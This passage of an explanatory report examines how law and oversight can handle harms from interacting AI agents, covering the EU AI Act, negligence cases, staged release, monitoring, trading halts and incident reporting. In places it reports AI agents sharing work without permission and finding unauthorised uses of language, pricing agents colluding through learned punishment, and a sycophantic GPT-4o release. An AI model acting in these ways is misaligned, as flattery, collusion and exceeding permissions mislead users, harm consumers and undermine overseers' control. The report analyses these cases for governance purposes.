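The fourth pattern appeared about seven months later, but in a laboratory's tests rather than a power grid. It also fits the term "emergent communication" only loosely, because researchers usually use that term for signals that agents invent, while OpenAI's agents wrote mostly in English and found an unauthorised use for it. Experiments with simulated pricing and learning had already shown the second and third patterns, so finding them in an energy market would mainly confirm that those results apply there too.

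Darius and colleagues consider Hammond's report the closest to their own and say they generalised many of its risks, which makes the warnings harder to prove wrong. Their study does distinguish sudden catastrophes from slow erosion, such as the polarisation of society by social media. The narrowing of science is closer to slow erosion than to any of Hammond's seven factors, although it arises from people using AI tools, not from agents interacting with one another.

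Researchers could test how well such lists predict incidents by mixing short descriptions of real incidents with equally plausible invented ones, then asking readers who don't know which are real to match each description to the warnings. If the invented incidents fitted just as well, the list would help people organise past incidents but would be of little use for predicting future ones.

A warning is easier to test when it states the conditions under which the outcome should occur. A warning based on the July incident might be that agents trained to work in teams will share their work without permission if they have a common place to leave messages and face problems they can't solve. A developer could run 50 such groups in a sealed environment. If almost none of the groups shared work without permission, the prediction would be wrong.

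## What law and oversight can do without precise forecasts

Lawmakers often regulate things whose effects they can't forecast exactly. Some rules depend on what a developer intends, which is a poor guide to what a group of agents will do. Others use the kind of harm a careful person would expect, or measurements taken while the systems run.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts most duties on the provider, the company that markets an AI system under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning a use outside that purpose which may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems".

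That phrase does not cover what the three grocery firms did, because they all used their buying agents exactly as intended, so there was no misuse. The Act's article on risk management partly closes this gap by requiring providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks in intended use as well. High-risk systems are mainly those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act would therefore cover a screening program shared by ten employers, but not an ordinary agent that buys rice or sets prices.

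Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, they have to collect data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime and, "where relevant", analyse its interaction with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155* includes other devices and software in that analysis. This monitoring is useful because a system's purpose doesn't reveal how it responds to other systems. But the duty doesn't give a provider the right to see a rival's logs.

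Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists most of the current dates.

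| What the rules cover | Date for compliance |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | On release |
| Older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Article 72 has formally applied since August 2026, but it will probably have little effect until the later dates, when the rules that define high-risk systems begin to apply. Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption is a weakness where agents interact, because a system can start to cause harm when other agents join its market, even if its own design stays the same.

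### Whether one provider answers for many

None of these provisions makes one provider responsible for an effect that many produce together. Each provider must assess only its own system or model, so ten providers could all comply while their systems jointly caused harm. The provisions come closest to covering monoculture, because the definition of systemic risk includes harm that spreads widely from one model to the products built on it. But that definition would not cover the rice shortage, which required only three simple thresholds.

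A regulator may be able to see more than any single company. The Omnibus makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office can order these providers to keep data and explain their systems, so it could compare records that rivals would not share with one another. National authorities remain responsible for most systems built on another company's model, so evidence about a single market could still be split among several regulators. The Omnibus mentions agentic AI only once, in a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

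One new ban in the Act covers unintended outcomes as well as intended ones. From 2 December 2026, the Act will prohibit AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to systems intended to produce such material, and to systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A regulator can test whether an outcome is reproducible by running the system repeatedly. Lawmakers could write a similar test for groups of agents, such as whether pricing agents reach high prices in most of 100 simulated markets, although the result would depend on which rivals the regulator included.

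### Foreseeable kinds of harm

Courts have long dealt with imperfect foresight. In English law and legal systems derived from it, people who carelessly cause harm usually have to pay only for the kinds of harm a reasonable person would have foreseen.

The leading case is *The Wagon Mound* (1961), named after a ship that spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal, therefore held that the operator did not have to pay for the fire damage, even though anyone could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf.

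In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and badly burned one of them. The House of Lords held that the Post Office was liable because a child being burned by a lamp was a foreseeable kind of harm, even though the explosion that caused the burns was not foreseeable.

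This standard suits pattern predictions. A court that applied it to the rice shortage would ask whether a careful firm would have known that agents which order more as stock falls can cause a shortage, even if the firm could not have named the Monday on which the shelves emptied. Published experiments and incident reports make it harder for a firm to deny that it should have known.

Liability depends heavily on how broadly a court defines the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of very hot liquid, and a chemical reaction then threw the liquid over a worker. A splash was foreseeable and would have burned him in much the same way, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of event and rejected his claim. A court could likewise define the harm from pricing agents as "high prices", which are foreseeable, or as "coordination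 through learned punishment", which fewer shopkeepers would have known about.

Courts can also act on small probabilities. In 1966, the Privy Council considered the Sydney fire again, in a claim by the owners of ships at the wharf. This time, the evidence suggested that a competent engineer would have seen a slight risk of fire. Stopping the spill would have cost nothing, so the Privy Council held the company liable. A forecast of a 1 percent chance of harm might therefore be enough to require a cheap precaution.

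Showing that a collective harm was foreseeable does not show who caused it. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. In the original rice example, the first firm's agent doubled its order when stock fell to 370 bags, and without that extra order there would have been no shortage. If the second firm's agent had the same threshold, the three firms would order 500 bags in total. Had either of those two firms ordered its usual 100, the total would still have been 400, more than the 370 in stock. Each of the two could truthfully say that the warehouse would have sold out anyway.

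Courts have sometimes relaxed this test. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California held that manufacturers of a harmful drug could be liable in proportion to their market shares, because the claimant could not tell which of them had made the pills her mother took. A court could divide responsibility among agents' owners in a similar way, but each drug manufacturer had sold a harmful product, whereas a buying agent may be harmless until it interacts with others. Courts are also often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, so a household that paid too much for rice might have no claim in negligence.

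### Collingridge's dilemma

Courts mostly act after the harm. A regulator who wants to act earlier faces a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to prefer options that let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply.

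Software is usually easier to change than a road network. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day because the model ran on the company's own servers. But a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, notes that once an agent has made a binding deal with another organisation's agent, or sent it data, the first agent's owner can't undo this alone. The owner has to rely on cooperation, contracts or courts, all of which are much slower than the agents.

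### Who is able to act

Reid and colleagues classify deployments by how much common control exists over the agents:

- Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent and can stop any of them.
- Under *federated governance*, several organisations run agents under shared rules, for example in an online marketplace. Each controls its own agents, while the platform or agreement controls what passes between them.
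- In *open environments*, agents deal with unknown agents on the internet, and no central authority governs them.

An organisation can lose sole control of a system without noticing. If a shop builds a service agent for human customers and one customer sends an AI agent instead, the shop then controls only part of the system.

Some of the framework's controls work without a forecast of what will go wrong. One is the structured handoff, in which agents pass each other forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In the framework's example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. If the booking agent receives the request as free text, it assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form with the airport and cabin class left blank makes the agent stop and ask for those details. The form's designer doesn't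 have to predict which wrong assumption an agent will make. But forms work less well between organisations, which may interpret a field such as "deadline" differently.

Reid and colleagues present these controls as options, not requirements. In the grocery firms' case, only the warehouse could see and limit all three agents' orders, unless the firms agreed to share data or a regulator required them to.

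### Release in stages

A developer or platform can release agents gradually and stop if a measurement passes a set limit. In the example of the two analysts, each published forecast lowered the price of rice by 6p for every extra 10p in the forecast. If the forecast is 10p out when the second analyst starts, the error grows by a fifth each week, to 12p, 14p, 17p and then 21p. A rule to suspend the newest forecaster once the error passes 20p would take effect after four weeks. If three analysts started together, a 10p error would grow by four-fifths each week and reach 32p after two weeks, so a larger group would need a rule that takes effect sooner.

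Staged release can fail because the early stages are too small to show the effect. Companies often begin with 1 percent of users everywhere, but this will not reveal a harm that appears only when most traders in a market use agents. Releasing the agents to everyone in a few separate markets would reveal more, but each market counts as only one trial, however many transactions it contains. If 20 towns adopt buying agents and none has a shortage, the true chance of a shortage per town could still be as high as 14 percent. Bringing that figure down to 1 percent would take about 300 towns without a shortage.

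The developer also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's early users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a rule based on user approval would have let the release continue. The developer should decide in advance what result would stop a release, since a company that has announced a launch will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

### Monitoring the whole population

Some problems, such as many agents placing the same order at the same moment, are visible only in data from all the agents together. A monitor can detect them by tracking changes in totals, like the number of orders, without knowing any agent's goals. The main obstacle is access, because each organisation keeps its own logs and, as Reid and colleagues note, these are not compatible by default. A platform can require its members to share records, but nobody can require this across the open internet.

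A monitor can also raise too many false alarms. Suppose a serious failure starts on one day in 1,000, and a monitor catches 90 percent of failures but raises an alarm on 2 percent of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days it will catch nine of the ten failures and raise about 200 false alarms, so only about 4 percent of its alarms will be real. Staff who must investigate every alarm may soon stop taking them seriously.

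An alarm also has to reach someone who can act on it. Before the attack on Hugging Face, what one OpenAI team had noticed did not fully reach the company's leaders.

### Trading halts and rate limits

Stock exchanges have long used rules that respond to price movements whatever the cause. American exchanges pause share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, pause it again at 13 percent and stop it for the day at 20 percent. The 7 percent limit stopped trading four times in March 2020. During the Flash Crash, prices began to recover just after an automatic five-second pause in E-Mini trading.

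Halts can also worsen a fall, because traders anticipate them. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when a main share index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. The index reached both limits on the first day. Three days later it reached both again within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the system. A common explanation is that traders rushed to sell as the index neared a limit, fearing they would be locked in. The two limits were also so close together that little further selling was needed after the first halt to close the market.

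A rate limit restricts how much each agent can do in a given time, and its effect depends on the number chosen. If the rice warehouse lets each firm buy at most 100 bags a week, the shortage never starts. If the limit is 120, the 370 bags fall to 350 the next week, then to 330 and 300. From then on, the first two firms get 120 bags each and the third gets 60. Compared with having no limit, the looser limit delays the shortage by two weeks and leaves 40 households without rice instead of 100. The delay is useful if someone uses it to find the cause. However, a strict limit would also stop a firm from buying more when it gains customers.

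Neither tool helps much against slow changes. If pricing agents raise prices by half a percent a month, they will never trigger a halt designed for crashes, but customers will be paying about 27 percent more after four years. To catch this, an authority would need to compare prices with costs or with similar markets where people set the prices.

### Diverse models and incident reports

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to check which of their agents share a model, training data or style of prompt, and to vary these, especially where one agent checks another's work. Organisations can test whether their agents make the same mistakes without forecasting which mistakes will occur. Varying the agents may not help, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes and an organisation usually can't see which models its trading partners use. It also doesn't address harm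 that arises from how different agents respond to one another, as in the rice shortage.

Incident reports help people recognise patterns that nobody predicted. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. The definition covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly", which may include its part in a failure involving several systems. But less serious failures may give the earliest warning, and companies have little reason to publicise them. Reid and colleagues find that public databases mostly record harms that are already public, and that no database collects the subtler failures companies find internally.

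One possible remedy is a confidential reporting system like the one NASA has run since 1976 for American pilots and air traffic controllers, who can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. A similar system for AI agents would also have to record how many agents were running. If reports double while the number of agents triples, the rate per agent falls by a third. But tripling the number of agents creates about nine times as many pairs that could interact, so the rate per pair falls by more than three-quarters. Investigators have to decide which rate matters before they can say whether things are improving.

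### The objection to precaution

Critics argue that precaution against unspecified effects has no natural limit, because someone can always imagine another harm and no test can rule out every harm. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including precaution itself, because each carries some risk. For example, a regulator that blocks buying agents may prevent a shortage, but may also keep food prices higher and increase food waste.

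Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they can't characterise or guarantee. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent to a few narrow tasks, which also rules out many uses that might have been valuable.

The best reply is that the disruption from a precaution can be limited in advance. The imperfect monitor described above would raise about seven false alarms a year. If each one paused the market for 15 minutes, the pauses would add up to less than two hours of trading a year, whereas a ban that lasts until someone proves the agents safe could last indefinitely. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations might treat an agent somewhat like an apprentice, whose record builds up over time, though they note that an AI system can't be held to account as an employee can. A developer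 could give an agent a small budget and raise it after each period without trouble.

To limit the benefits lost to a restriction, a rule has to state when the restriction ends as well as when it begins. Otherwise, officials who fear blame for the next incident could keep extending a temporary pause. The reply also depends on people being able to reverse the step and bear whatever harm occurs before the halt. This is reasonable for a rice market, where a shortage lasts a week or two after someone intervenes. It is much less so for publishing a powerful model's weights or letting agents control weapons, because the first failure might be permanent. Sunstein's objection is hardest to answer in such cases, where a regulator has to decide beforehand how much benefit to give up, often without a reliable estimate of the risk.
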